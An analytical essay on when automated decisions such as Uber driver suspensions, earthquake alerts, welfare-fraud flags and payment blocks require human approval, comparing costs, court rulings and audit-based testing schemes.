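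The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined Uber's removal of four drivers more closely in April 2023. According to the law firm account in BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, it found that Uber had removed three of them by solely automated decisions. Uber hadn't explained how its employees influenced the result, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or heard their side. The fourth driver had attended an interview before losing his account, which made real human involvement plausible.

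WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that Uber hadn't shown that its team in Kraków performed "much more than a purely symbolic act". There was also no example of the team contacting a driver after a temporary block and then deciding the case based on their conversation.

Having two reviewers with the power to say no wasn't enough, because Uber couldn't show how they had used that power. This is a good reason to keep a record of each review, as the ICO's draft recommends. Uber also refused to explain the decisions to the drivers, arguing that this would reveal trade secrets, but the appeal court rejected that argument. According to WageIndicator's *October 2023* (2023), the District Court later found that Uber had failed to comply with the appeal ruling for two drivers and owed €584,000 in penalties.

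### The €825 million fine

Those cases were about permanently removing drivers. The Dutch regulator's August 2026 fine also covers the temporary suspensions that software imposed by itself.

The case began in 2020 with a complaint to the French regulator, CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. It passed to the Dutch regulator because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the regulator found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber automatically suspended drivers whom it suspected of fraud or whose customer ratings were too low. Uber permanently removed those whose ratings stayed low. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that grounds for suspecting fraud included taking needless detours to raise the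 fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them.

According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the regulator considered these decisions solely automated because no person took any part in them, and significant because a driver with a blocked account can't take rides or earn money. The regulator separately found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about its automated decisions.

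The regulator's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being". According to Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making*, the regulator also said that such a review must be able to change the outcome. PPC Land calculated that the fine was about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 worldwide turnover. The legal maximum is 4%.

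Uber has appealed, and no court has yet issued a final ruling. The company told Sterling that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never made them permanent without human review. It also denies the finding on low ratings, saying it has never automated permanent removals of any kind. It considers the fine disproportionate, partly because it removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

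The company also says the practices are long over. Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026) reports that Uber ended the temporary fraud suspensions in 2021 and the removals for low ratings in 2022. Uber told the Associated Press that its current process includes human reviews and a chance to appeal (*Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions*, 2026).

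The small number of removals and the end of the practices may support a lower fine, but they don't make the earlier decisions lawful. Uber's point about brief suspensions matters more for early decisions in general. If a short suspension doesn't count as significant, a company can suspend first and have a person review the decision later without coming under Article 22.

### Is a temporary suspension already significant?

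The Dutch regulator considers restricting an account a significant decision, at least when the account is how someone earns a living. The ICO's draft discusses a case closer to the payment platform's, and says that an automated freeze on a bank account over possible fraud can be a significant decision because it affects the person's finances and may cause further problems elsewhere.

The threshold can be lower still. Gellert and colleagues report that in a 2021 case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the Amsterdam District Court found automatic deductions from drivers' pay for invalid rides significant because they affected the drivers' rights under their contract. Ola's system for detecting irregularities didn't reach the threshold because the drivers hadn't shown that it affected them enough. A day without work could easily cost a driver more than a deduction for one ride.

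Uber can rely on the European regulators' guidelines on Article 22, under which it matters whether an effect is prolonged or permanent. A ten-minute block is therefore easier to defend than one lasting a week. But when the software imposes a block, nobody can know how long it will last unless somebody has set a deadline for ending it. Suspensions that are brief on average can still last for days in particular cases. A suspension also hurts a full-time driver more than someone who drives on Sunday evenings.

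The ICO has a practical answer to that last problem. An organisation that can't confidently tell whom a decision will affect significantly should apply the safeguards to everyone. The payment platform probably can't tell in the first hour which shopkeepers depend on that day's takings. It would be safer to treat every suspension of a person's account as significant. (Article 22 protects people and not companies, so it would cover a shopkeeper trading in her own name but not a large retailer.)

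The regulator seems to have the better argument about drivers who lose their income. It is still uncertain how short a block must be to fall outside Article 22, and Uber's appeal may settle this.

### Delay, volume and nominal approval

Some decisions can't wait for approval. An earthquake warning is useless if the shaking starts before an official approves it. Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't require approval for such warnings, because it covers only decisions about individuals that rely on their personal data. Supporters of prior approval can accept automatic warnings and emergency braking while insisting on approval for suspensions.

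Fraud is harder because delay has victims too. Suppose each of the platform's 200 flagged accounts needs a 15-minute review, including the phone call. That is 50 hours of work. As before, delay costs €20 an hour per account, a review costs €40, the reviewer is right 95% of the time and each uncorrected error costs €1,000. If the reviewers start at once and work in parallel without a break, the approximate costs are:

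| | Average wait | Cost of waiting | Cost of reviews | Cost of errors | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suspend at once, no review | None | €0 | €0 | €60,000 | €60,000 |
| Approval, 1 reviewer | 25 hours | €100,000 | €8,000 | €10,000 | €118,000 |
| Approval, 3 reviewers | 8 hours | €33,000 | €8,000 | €10,000 | €51,000 |
| Approval, 10 reviewers | 2.5 hours | €10,000 | €8,000 | €10,000 | €28,000 |

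Prior approval costs almost twice as much as suspending every flagged account without review when there is one reviewer, but less than half as much when there are ten. The delay therefore depends heavily on staffing, which the platform controls. Supporters can fairly say that a company shouldn't create a queue by hiring too few reviewers and then cite the queue as a reason to do without them. Still, ten reviewers won't always be available at three in the morning, and a sudden wave of fraud could overwhelm them. Prior approval would also have less of an advantage over a quick review after suspension than over no review at all.

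The platform can reduce the number of approvals it needs by acting less drastically. It could hold one suspicious payment for an hour and leave the rest of the account working while a person investigates. A short hold on a small payment is less likely to be significant, though a hold on a month's rent might be. Under the UK draft, the platform can't review only a sample of the suspensions and call all of them human decisions.

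Approval also becomes a formality when reviewers have too many cases. An employee with hundreds of cases and a few seconds for each will tend to agree with the machine. The Dutch consultation document cites research on social media moderators who worked under this pressure, with low pay and little legal or technical training. The researcher concluded that the moderators had very little real influence over the decisions.

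Many organisations may not notice that this has happened to them. The ICO spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* quotes its finding that many employers who automate recruitment probably rely on solely automated decisions. Police in Durham, England, had a similar problem with software that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decisions, but the EDPS says they frequently followed the software.

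Supporters reply that nominal approval does not count as prior approval, and the law increasingly supports this view. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The European Data Protection Supervisor recommends that organisations treat a system as if it were acting alone when their staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

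Organisations can also make it harder to approve without thinking. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests having reviewers decide some cases before they see the algorithm's answer and mixing in random cases that the algorithm didn't flag. It also recommends presenting results neutrally, since a risk score in red can suggest guilt before the reviewer has read anything.

These measures need to work, because a reviewer who approves everything leaves the platform worse off than if it had no review. With ten such reviewers, all 60 false alarms would stand, and waiting and reviews would add €18,000, for a total cost of €78,000. To recover the €18,000, the reviewers would have to catch at least 18 of the 60 false alarms without wrongly clearing any frauds. Experiments on automation bias give some reason to doubt that reviewers will manage this reliably.

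## The case for acting at once and reviewing soon afterwards

People who favour acting at once would have the platform suspend all 200 flagged accounts in the first hour. Reviewers would start straight away and confirm or lift each suspension within hours. The 60 honest shopkeepers would lose some sales, but the 140 fraudsters couldn't keep stealing while their cases awaited review.

The argument for acting at once is strongest when a decision is useful only briefly. If a review takes fifteen minutes and the chance to prevent harm lasts ten seconds, requiring approval means not acting at all. Hiring more reviewers doesn't help, because a reviewer with only one case would still be too slow.

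### Earthquake warnings

The US Geological Survey (USGS) runs ShakeAlert, which has sent public earthquake warnings in California since 2019 and in Oregon and Washington since 2021. The Congressional Research Service's *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System* (2025) explains how the system uses the gap between an earthquake's fast P-waves and its slower, more damaging S-waves. The sensors nearest the epicentre detect the P-waves and send the data to processing centres, where software estimates the earthquake's position and size and the areas likely to shake. Apps and phone networks then deliver the warning, ideally before the S-waves arrive.

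According to ShakeAlert, one of its methods for detecting earthquakes can work with half a second of data per station, though it needs P-wave signals from at least four stations and from 40% of the stations nearby. The MyShake phone app issues warnings from an estimated magnitude of 4.5. Wireless Emergency Alerts, which reach phones without an app, are sent from 5.0, according to the State of California's *Earthquake Warning California*.

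People who get an earthquake warning can take cover, trains can slow down, and lifts can stop at the nearest floor and open their doors. A few seconds make a large difference. The Congressional Research Service reports that app warnings generally arrived within five seconds, early enough in most cases for people to protect themselves. Wireless Emergency Alerts often arrived after the shaking had started.

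For most natural hazards, scientists and emergency managers decide together what warning to issue. Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019), in *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, point out that neither group has time to approve an earthquake alert. They also studied how many false alarms to accept from such a system. They simulated 10 million earthquakes and gave the warning system the exact size and position of each one. It still made many mistakes, because the shaking at a given place typically differs from the best forecast by about a factor of two.

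The results below are for a user who suffers damage when ground acceleration reaches 20% of gravity, which is very strong shaking.

| Chance of damage needed for an alert | Damaging earthquakes with an alert | Alerts that are false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 2% | 6% |
| 50% | 28% | 31% |
| 10% | 73% | 70% |

The best setting depends on r, the cost of the damage an alert could prevent divided by the cost of acting on the alert. The share of preventable losses that the system saves is

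saving = (1 − (f + 1) / r) / (m + 1)

where f is the number of false alerts for each correct one and m is the number of missed earthquakes for each correct alert. Suppose the damage costs 100 times as much as ducking under a desk. Acting only when the chance of damage is at least 50% saves 28% of the losses. Acting at a 5% chance saves 80%, although 79% of the alerts are then false.

This reasoning applies only when acting is cheap. An emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor costs more than $250 million, so Minson and colleagues doubt that earthquake warnings are a good tool for nuclear plants.

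### The false alert of December 2025

At 8:07 a.m. on 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert warned of a magnitude-5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, but no earthquake had occurred. ShakeAlert doesn't serve Nevada, but it uses data from stations there because Californians can feel Nevada's earthquakes. People as far away as San Francisco received phone alerts with instructions to drop, take cover and hold on. A real earthquake would have left little time for anyone to approve the warning. According to the automatic record from ShakeAlert (2025), the system predicted shaking in Carson City about 7 seconds after the message and in Reno after about 12.

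Staff watch ShakeAlert around the clock. Its chief scientist, Jeff McGuire, explains in FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025) that they checked the data once the alert was out, concluded that the alert was false and had the earthquake removed from the USGS website. This took only moments, but the alarms had already gone off.

USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (January 2026) traced the alert to five stations near the California–Nevada border. Three produced false readings because communications between Reno and the processing centres malfunctioned. A fourth had a faulty seismometer, and the fifth, in an urban area, picked up local noise. The software's safeguards against such signals weren't good enough. In *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (Graff, 2025), Angie Lux of the Berkeley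 Seismology Lab, which helps run ShakeAlert, said the system should have discarded the bad data. ShakeAlert's operators temporarily disconnected some of the Nevada stations.

Requiring four stations protects well against stations that fail separately, but less well against a fault that several share. The communications problem alone produced three false readings, one short of the minimum. The broken seismometer and the local noise brought the total to five.

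A human check would probably have stopped this alert, since the staff on watch soon recognised the mistake, but it would also have delayed every real warning. KQED's *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by ‘Something Out in the Field’* cites a MyShake statement that the system had delivered more than 170 real alerts since 2019.

ShakeAlert's earlier record on false alarms was good. From October 2019 to September 2023, the system detected 95 events that it put at magnitude 4.5 or above, and 94 were real earthquakes, according to *Status and performance of the ShakeAlert® earthquake early warning system* (Lux, Smith and colleagues, 2024). The other apparently didn't cause a false public warning, because Lux described the December 2025 alert as the first. Misses were more common. The Congressional Research Service counts 12 over the same period, seven because the system got the location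 wrong and five because it underestimated the magnitude.

Early estimates of an earthquake's magnitude can be far too low or too high. *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance* reports that the system's first estimate for a magnitude-7.0 earthquake off California in December 2024 was only 5.6, and came 15 seconds after the earthquake began. In June 2026, ShakeAlert initially overestimated a magnitude-5.6 earthquake in northern California. CBS News' *Northern California 5.6 magnitude earthquake prompts ShakeAlerts for over 1 million people* reports that the alert reached people hundreds of miles from the epicentre. Some were in Reno. Christie Rowe, who directs the Nevada Seismological Laboratory there, told Palma (2026), in *Unexpected earthquake alert reached Northern Nevadans*, that she would rather get an alert and feel nothing than miss one that mattered.

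False alarms still reduce public trust in the system somewhat. After the December alert, five members of Congress asked the USGS how it validates unusual readings before it warns the public (Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues, 2025). In March 2026 the agency's automatic detection system reported several more earthquakes that hadn't happened. SFist's *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out* (2026) lists their magnitudes as 3.2 to 3.8, and the false reports set off no phone alarms.

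Nobody approved the December warning, so it's also hard to say who should be held responsible for it. ShakeAlert's operations lead, Robert de Groot, said that "nobody dropped the ball", according to The Washington Times (2025). That's fair to the staff on watch, but supporters of prior approval would see the lack of anyone to hold responsible as part of the problem.

Reviewers also make mistakes. USGS's *Errata for Latest Earthquakes* lists errors in the agency's website posts and email notices, a separate service from the phone warnings. Seismologists often deleted reports of earthquakes that had not happened within 5 to 15 minutes. But in April 2012 the seismologist on duty did not recognise that the software had put an earthquake in the wrong place, and issued a "reviewed" version of the incorrect report, which stayed up for about another ten minutes. In August 2011 an analyst accidentally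 deleted the report of a real earthquake. It was back on the website about 40 minutes later, but the email subscribers who had received the deletion notice never got a correction.

### Decisions a system can change

Deleting a false earthquake report from a website doesn't undo the alarm it caused. An account suspension lasts longer, so lifting it early can still prevent much of the harm.

Achenchabe, Bondu and colleagues (2021), in *Early and Revocable Time Series Classification*, studied decisions that a system can change as more data arrives. They started from Economy, the method that compares the expected cost of deciding now with that of deciding later, and added a third cost, for reversals:

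total cost = C_m(ŷ | y) + C_d(t) + Σ C_cd

The first two terms are still the costs of error and delay, but ŷ is now the system's final answer and t is the time of its last change. C_cd is the cost of changing the decision once, and the Σ adds up this cost over all the changes. The system changes its answer only if the latest data favours a different one, the change would lower the expected total cost, and changing later isn't expected to lower it further.

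In one version of the self-driving car example, the car is travelling at 120 km/h and brakes for a dark shape 300 metres ahead that has only a 0.8% chance of being an obstacle. Its radar could confirm whether the shape is an obstacle, but only within 100 metres. Such weak evidence can justify braking because a collision would be much worse than a brief loss of speed.

A system can also reverse its decisions too readily, for example by suspending a shop at nine, restoring it at ten and suspending it again at eleven. Bondu and colleagues call this the dilemma between reactivity and stability, and suggest including a penalty for each change in the system's calculations.

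Suppose an uncorrected error costs a payment platform €1,000 and each change of decision costs €200. The platform has suspended a shop with a 70% chance of fraud, and an hour later new payments lower that chance to 45%. Keeping the shop suspended now has an expected cost of €550, while restoring it has an expected cost of €650, including €200 for the change. The platform should therefore keep the suspension until the chance of fraud falls below 40%. Once it has restored the shop, it should suspend it again only if the chance rises above 60%.

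The gap between 40% and 60% prevents constant switching. But a shopkeeper could reasonably object to staying suspended when she is probably honest, especially if most of the €200 is the platform's own administrative cost.

Bondu and colleagues would also factor the risk of reversal into the first decision. If the platform expects to lift a suspension soon, it has a reason to hold off. Achenchabe and colleagues prove that, with hindsight, a single decision at the right time is never worse than a decision followed by changes, so reversals are useful only because nobody knows the right time in advance.

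In tests on 34 public datasets, only 3% of first decisions were worth changing when the penalty for delay was low, and 8% when it was higher. Even so, systems that could change their decisions had significantly lower penalties than the original Economy over a wide range of settings. The version that accounted for the penalty for changing a decision beat Economy in more settings than the version that ignored it. Neither beat Economy when the penalty for one change was more than a tenth of the penalty for an error.

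On the platform, a change costs a fifth as much as an error, which is above that limit. But the limit may not apply there, because 30% of the platform's first decisions are wrong, which makes far more of them worth changing. The platform's reviewer can also phone the shop, while the software in these tests had to rely on the next measurements in the series.

### When acting at once is cheaper than waiting

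Waiting six hours was the platform's cheapest option when nobody corrected its errors. Suppose instead that reviewers catch some errors soon after the decision, and that each caught error costs €200 (the reversal cost) rather than €1,000.

Let q be the catch rate among the flagged accounts. The 60 frauds that the check never flagged are outside this calculation. The average cost of an error is then 1,000 − 800q euros. With an error rate of 30% at once and 12% after six hours, and a delay cost of €120 for the six hours, the expected costs per account are:

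acting at once = 0.30 × (1,000 − 800q)

waiting six hours = 0.12 × (1,000 − 800q) + 120

| Catch rate | Acting at once | Waiting six hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | €300 | €240 |
| 25% | €240 | €216 |
| 42% | €200 | €200 |
| 60% | €156 | €182 |
| 90% | €84 | €154 |

Acting at once costs less than waiting when q is above about 42%. Waiting avoids 18 errors per 100 accounts, but each of those errors would have cost less with better reviewers.

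The 42% threshold depends on the delay cost. At €10 an hour instead of €20, reviewers would have to catch 83% of the errors. At €30 an hour, acting at once is at least as cheap even if they catch none. The threshold also depends on the reversal cost. With the delay cost at €20 an hour, it rises to 67% if a caught error still costs €500. If a caught error costs more than about €667, acting at once is never cheaper, even if reviewers catch every error. Some shops may face costs that high, for example if they lose a whole weekend's trade.

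The formulas leave out the reviewers' time and the correct decisions that reviewers wrongly reverse. A review costs €40, so reviewing every suspension raises the cost of acting at once to 340 − 240q. The fair comparison is with the better way of waiting, in which the platform sends only the doubtful accounts to a reviewer after six hours, at an average cost of €180. To match that, acting at once needs a catch rate of at least 67%.

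Reviewers may also lift suspensions on fraudulent accounts. If they do this for 5% of the 140 frauds, at €1,000 each, the average cost per flagged account rises by another €35 and the required catch rate is 81%.

The platform's reviewer could meet that standard if she phones the shops and is right 95% of the time about both honest and fraudulent accounts. She would restore 57 of the 60 honest shops and leave three suspended, but she would also restore seven fraudsters. Acting at once would cost about €147 per account, including her time.

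Prior approval with ten reviewers cost about the same, €140 per account, but with three reviewers it cost about €255. While cases wait for review, the 140 fraudsters can keep stealing under prior approval, whereas provisional suspension keeps the 60 honest shops closed. The €200 reversal cost therefore depends on a reviewer reaching those shops quickly. With three reviewers and an average wait of eight hours, it could be much higher, and much of the advantage of suspending first could disappear.

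### The UK's new rules

UK law has allowed more automated decisions of this kind since 5 February 2026, when new rules under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 came into force. According to Inside Privacy (2026), the ICO describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards".

An organisation can automate most significant decisions if it informs the people affected, lets them respond and contest the decision, and provides human intervention when they ask for it. Stricter conditions still apply to decisions that use especially sensitive data. Under the general rules, the platform could therefore suspend a shopkeeper and have a person review the case afterwards, but it would have to do so only if the shopkeeper asked. The Dutch regulator, by contrast, wanted a person to look at Uber's suspensions first.

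Police and similar bodies have their own version in section 50C of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, which the 2025 Act inserted. They must normally provide the same safeguards, but section 50C(3) lets them withhold all of these, including notice of the decision, if the exemption is necessary for a listed reason and they reconsider the decision "as soon as reasonably practicable" with meaningful human involvement.

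The listed reasons for secrecy are to avoid obstructing an official inquiry or legal procedure, to avoid undermining efforts to fight crime or carry out criminal penalties, to protect public or national security, and to protect other people's rights and freedoms. Sometimes the need is obvious, as when a suspect may destroy evidence if police tell him that their software has flagged him.

Section 50C(3) is close to what supporters of acting first propose, because a person has to reconsider the decision whether or not anyone complains. It's weaker than an ordinary review in one respect, because a suspect who doesn't know about the decision can't point out that the software has confused him with somebody else. The reviewer may therefore have little more evidence than the software used. The section also sets no fixed deadline, and what is "reasonably practicable" may depend on how many reviewers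 the police have.

### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

Michigan took money from people based on automated fraud findings, many of which it reviewed only years later. Its Unemployment Insurance Agency used software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. According to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016), MiDAS decided whether people qualified for benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud. Innocent people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars. The state's Auditor General found that the agency needed to better explain to people why it had accused them.

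An opinion from the Michigan Courts (2020) describes the case of one of them, Grant Bauserman. After the agency demanded that he repay his benefits, he sent it several letters of explanation. Two included a letter from his former employer, Eaton, stating that a payment he received in 2014 was for work he had done in 2013 and that Eaton hadn't employed him while he was drawing benefits. The agency still intercepted his state and federal tax refunds on 16 June 2015.

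The state collected a lot of money from people it accused of fraud. Michigan Public (2016) reports that the penalties and interest in a state fund grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. The legislature had just used $10 million from the fund to help balance the state budget. A government that can spend the penalties it collects has less reason to look for people it has wrongly accused.

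A state review published in December 2016 found an error rate of 93% in the fraud cases that the computer system had decided (Associated Press, 2017). The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency was also reviewing about 28,000 fraud findings from 2013 to 2015. Its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that it had reversed 47.5% of those it had reviewed so far that year. Some of the findings were up to four years old by then.

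Bauserman sued in September 2015. An early dispute was about whether he and the other plaintiffs had given notice of their claims within six months, according to Justia's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*. In July 2022, seven years after the agency took his refunds, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that he could seek damages. The ruling lets people sue the state for money in most cases where its officers violate their constitutional rights, according to *State Constitutional Violations by Unemployment Agency* from the ACLU of Michigan, a civil liberties group that supported his side. The right to sue didn't guarantee a refund, and it's much less clear how much people got back than how much the state collected.

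### Limits on acting first

Defenders of provisional decisions reply that Michigan had no reason to hurry. MiDAS was looking for fraud in benefits the state had already paid, so the agency could have spent a month reading Bauserman's letters with little harm. There is no case for acting at once when waiting does almost no harm. Michigan also failed to review its decisions promptly. The agency did not say until autumn 2015, after it had taken Bauserman's refunds, that employees would start double-checking the findings.

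The reply is convincing, but defenders who make it must accept some limits. The first is to act before review only when waiting would do real harm, and to take the mildest action that prevents that harm. For example, the platform could hold a suspicious shop's payouts but let it keep selling. If that cut the cost of a caught error from €200 to €50, the required catch rate in the simple comparison would fall from 42% to 35%.

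Holding money is also easier to reverse than taking it. In 2022 a Michigan judge ordered the state to stop seizing money from people who were still contesting claims that they had been overpaid unemployment benefits (Michigan Public, 2022). That case was about pandemic payments, but the same rule would have protected Bauserman's tax refunds if the agency had treated his letters as a challenge.

A reviewer should also look at every provisional suspension without waiting for a complaint, and the customer should hear about the suspension immediately unless there is a strong reason for secrecy. Defenders usually want a deadline, so that a suspension can't continue just because nobody has reviewed it.

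The reviewer may still miss errors. Suppose she lifts 15 of the 200 suspensions, all of them correctly. She has caught every error if only 15 of the accounts were honest, but just a quarter of the errors if 60 were, in which case the platform should have waited. Her record of decisions is the same either way, so the platform can't tell from that record alone what share of the errors she catches.

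## The case for testing the whole review process

People who favour testing want the platform to measure its reviewer's catch rate before relying on her. They would test the automated check, the reviewer and the procedure together, and let them decide real cases only if the results are good enough.

### Green's criticism of oversight laws

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on how people should supervise government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise officials' discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that they all assume people can catch an algorithm's mistakes. He found none that required an agency to test how well its staff and the algorithm worked together before launch.

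In his view, the assumption makes flawed algorithms look safe enough to adopt, and it shifts blame from the leaders who chose them to the staff who operate them. Detroit police wrongly arrested a man after an incorrect facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Austria's employment service praises its algorithm for jobseekers as objective and precise, but when critics object, it calls the algorithm a "second opinion" for staff to check.

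Green gives good evidence that testing requirements are lacking, but ten of his 41 documents are manuals, court rulings and similar texts about controversial American risk-assessment tools, so his counts don't describe oversight law in general. Regulators have also become more specific since 2022. The British and Dutch drafts set out what a reviewer must know and be able to change, though they still contain little about proving that the reviewer catches errors.

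His claim that reviewers usually fail rests on experiments that need a closer look. He mentions one exception, the child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The case for testing holds even if reviewers don't usually fail, as long as some do well, others do badly, and nobody can tell in advance which will.

The Detroit and Austrian examples show that blame can shift, but not how often it does. In the Uber case, the regulator fined the company rather than its risk team, and Michigan's Supreme Court let people seek damages from the state.

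Green also argues that even a perfect reviewer could do harm by making an unjust system harder to oppose. People who object to police facial recognition as a form of surveillance would still object if it made no mistakes. Measuring how many errors reviewers catch can't settle that dispute, so Green wants a political decision as well as a test.

### Justification first, then approval

Green's alternative has two stages. In the first, the agency writes a report on whether the algorithm should have any role in the decision. Some uses may be unacceptable however accurate the algorithm is. For the rest, this depends on how much individual judgement the decision needs and how reliable the algorithm has proved. A reliable algorithm can largely handle decisions that need little judgement. People should decide alone if the algorithm is unreliable and the decision needs a lot of judgement. In mixed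 cases, people should also decide alone unless careful tests show that the algorithm helps them.

The payment platform's check would probably be a mixed case. Whether a thief is using an account is mostly a factual question, but 30% of the suspensions would be wrong.

The agency must also show that its staff can supervise the algorithm. Green suggests laboratory experiments with ordinary volunteers, which are quick and cheap, followed by experiments with the professionals who would use it. The agency would also need a plan for monitoring staff after launch, for example by recording when they overrule the algorithm and checking for racial disparities. The burden of proof is on the agency, so it may not use the algorithm without good evidence.

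In the second stage, the agency publishes the report, and the public or an elected body approves or rejects the plan. Green's local model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he suggests a version of the American notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and must respond to public comments. His proposal covers only governments. A private payment platform has no council, so a regulator would have to approve or reject its plan.

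### Amsterdam's welfare algorithm

Amsterdam came close to following both stages with Slimme Check, an algorithm that selected welfare applications for investigation. According to the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam, a council of residents and interest groups advised against it in March 2022, partly because the algorithm treated age as a sign of risk. The developers removed variables that might discriminate and went ahead with a pilot in 2023.

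*Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, a report by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, explains that the city had tested the algorithm first. The city ran it on about a year of recent applications, and experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one to be wrongly flagged. The developers gave some of the training cases more weight and others less, and the gap almost disappeared.

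In the pilot, the algorithm showed the opposite bias and was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The alderman in charge stopped the project in November 2023, and the city council agreed the following April.

According to the city, the algorithm appeared to do better than the old method in the pilot and raised fewer false alarms, though the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports found mostly an increase in investigations, with almost no improvement in the chance that an investigation would find a problem. The algorithm completely replaced the old screening during the pilot, so the city couldn't compare the two on applications from the same period.

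The council had the power to stop the project at the approval stage. But the corrected algorithm had looked fair before launch, and only live use revealed the new bias. Monitoring after launch is therefore at least as important as testing before it.

In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, Engstrom and Ho (2020) propose that an agency adopting an algorithm have staff decide a random set of cases without it, which would provide the missing comparison. They leave open how often the agency should repeat the comparison. The platform could, for example, hide the check's flags on some accounts and later compare the analysts' results on those accounts with their results on the others. The accounts with hidden flags would lose any benefit of the check.

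Staff behavior can also bias the comparison. Staff who are used to the algorithm may look only for the problems it flags, so Engstrom and Ho would include people with long experience from before it was introduced. Analysts who fear for their jobs may work unusually hard on the comparison cases, and those who like the algorithm may not try hard enough.

### Permission to automate

Amsterdam could send investigators to check whether a flag was right. A payment platform may have to wait weeks for customers to report fraud, and by then the thieves may have changed their methods. Deng's August 2026 study is about what a fraud team may automate while it waits.

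The manager first sets error limits, such as at most 2% fraud among automatic approvals and at most 5% honest payments among automatic blocks. The procedure then runs every period, which may be an hour or a day:

1. The system picks a fixed share of all payments at random for audit, whatever their fraud scores.
2. It uses only those audits whose results have arrived.
3. For each possible cut-off score, it takes past audits from a time window chosen without looking at the errors. It counts the audits and the errors, and works out the average age of the results.
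4. It calculates a cautious upper estimate of the error rate and adds an allowance for age. If the total is within the limit, it permits automation up to that cut-off.
5. It automates the widest permitted range of scores and sends everything else to people. If the ranges for approving and blocking overlap, it turns off automatic blocking.

The test in the fourth step is

U + L × age ≤ α

where U is the upper estimate, age is the average age of the audit results, and α is the limit. L is the most that the manager assumes the error rate could have risen per period. Old evidence counts for less because its allowance uses up more of the limit.

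On one day, for example, the system had 6,643 usable audits of low-scoring payments, with an average age of about 15 days. The audits had found 85 errors, for an observed error rate of 1.28% and an upper estimate of 1.906%. With no allowance for the audits' age, the upper estimate was within the 2% limit, so the system approved 2,777 of the day's 3,267 payments automatically. People decided the other 490 and audited 308 of the automatic approvals. Once the outcomes were known, 1.48% of the automatic approvals were fraudulent.

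This cut-off would have failed if the manager had assumed that the error rate could rise by as little as 0.007 percentage points a day.

### What the tests found

Deng tested the procedure on 334,125 online payments, 140,021 card payments from a single day and 13,123 Bitcoin transactions. The outcomes were already known, so Deng simulated the audits by revealing a random share of them after a delay. The limit on fraud among automatic approvals was 2% for the online payments and Bitcoin, and 0.1% for the card payments.

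In the table, the first figure is the share of cases automated and the second is the share that people had to look at. The two add up to more than 100% because people also audit some automated cases.

| Policy | Online payments | Card payments | Bitcoin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People review everything | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| Cut-offs fixed from earlier audits | 81.9% / 26.3% | 88.6% / 29.1% | 86.6% / 39.4% |
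| Rival method using current audits | 85.4% / 23.2% | 76.4% / 38.9% | 83.8% / 41.4% |
| Deng's method, no age allowance | 84.4% / 24.1% | 67.4% / 46.0% | 81.3% / 43.1% |

Deng's method didn't save the most work on any of the three datasets. All three automated policies kept their overall error rates within the limits, including the one that never updated its cut-offs. But on the Bitcoin data, each went over a limit in about a fifth of the period-by-period checks.

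The advantage of Deng's method is that, if its assumptions hold, it has only a small, preset chance of ever permitting automation where the underlying error rate is above the limit. This guarantee should matter most when fraud changes quickly, but these datasets may not have contained a large enough change to show the benefit.

When results arrive late, the method has fewer and older results to work with, so it can permit much less automation. In a 12-step test with a fifth of the Bitcoin transactions audited, it automated 75.3% of cases when results arrived immediately, but only 42.4% when they arrived seven steps late. On the card data, with a tenth audited, it could permit some automation 25.4% of the time with immediate results and 2.9% of the time with a seven-hour delay.

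The age allowance reduces automation further. If the manager assumes the error rate could rise each day by 1% of the limit, automation of online payments falls from 84.4% to 53.0%. If the assumed daily rise is 2.5% of the limit, it falls to 5.4%.

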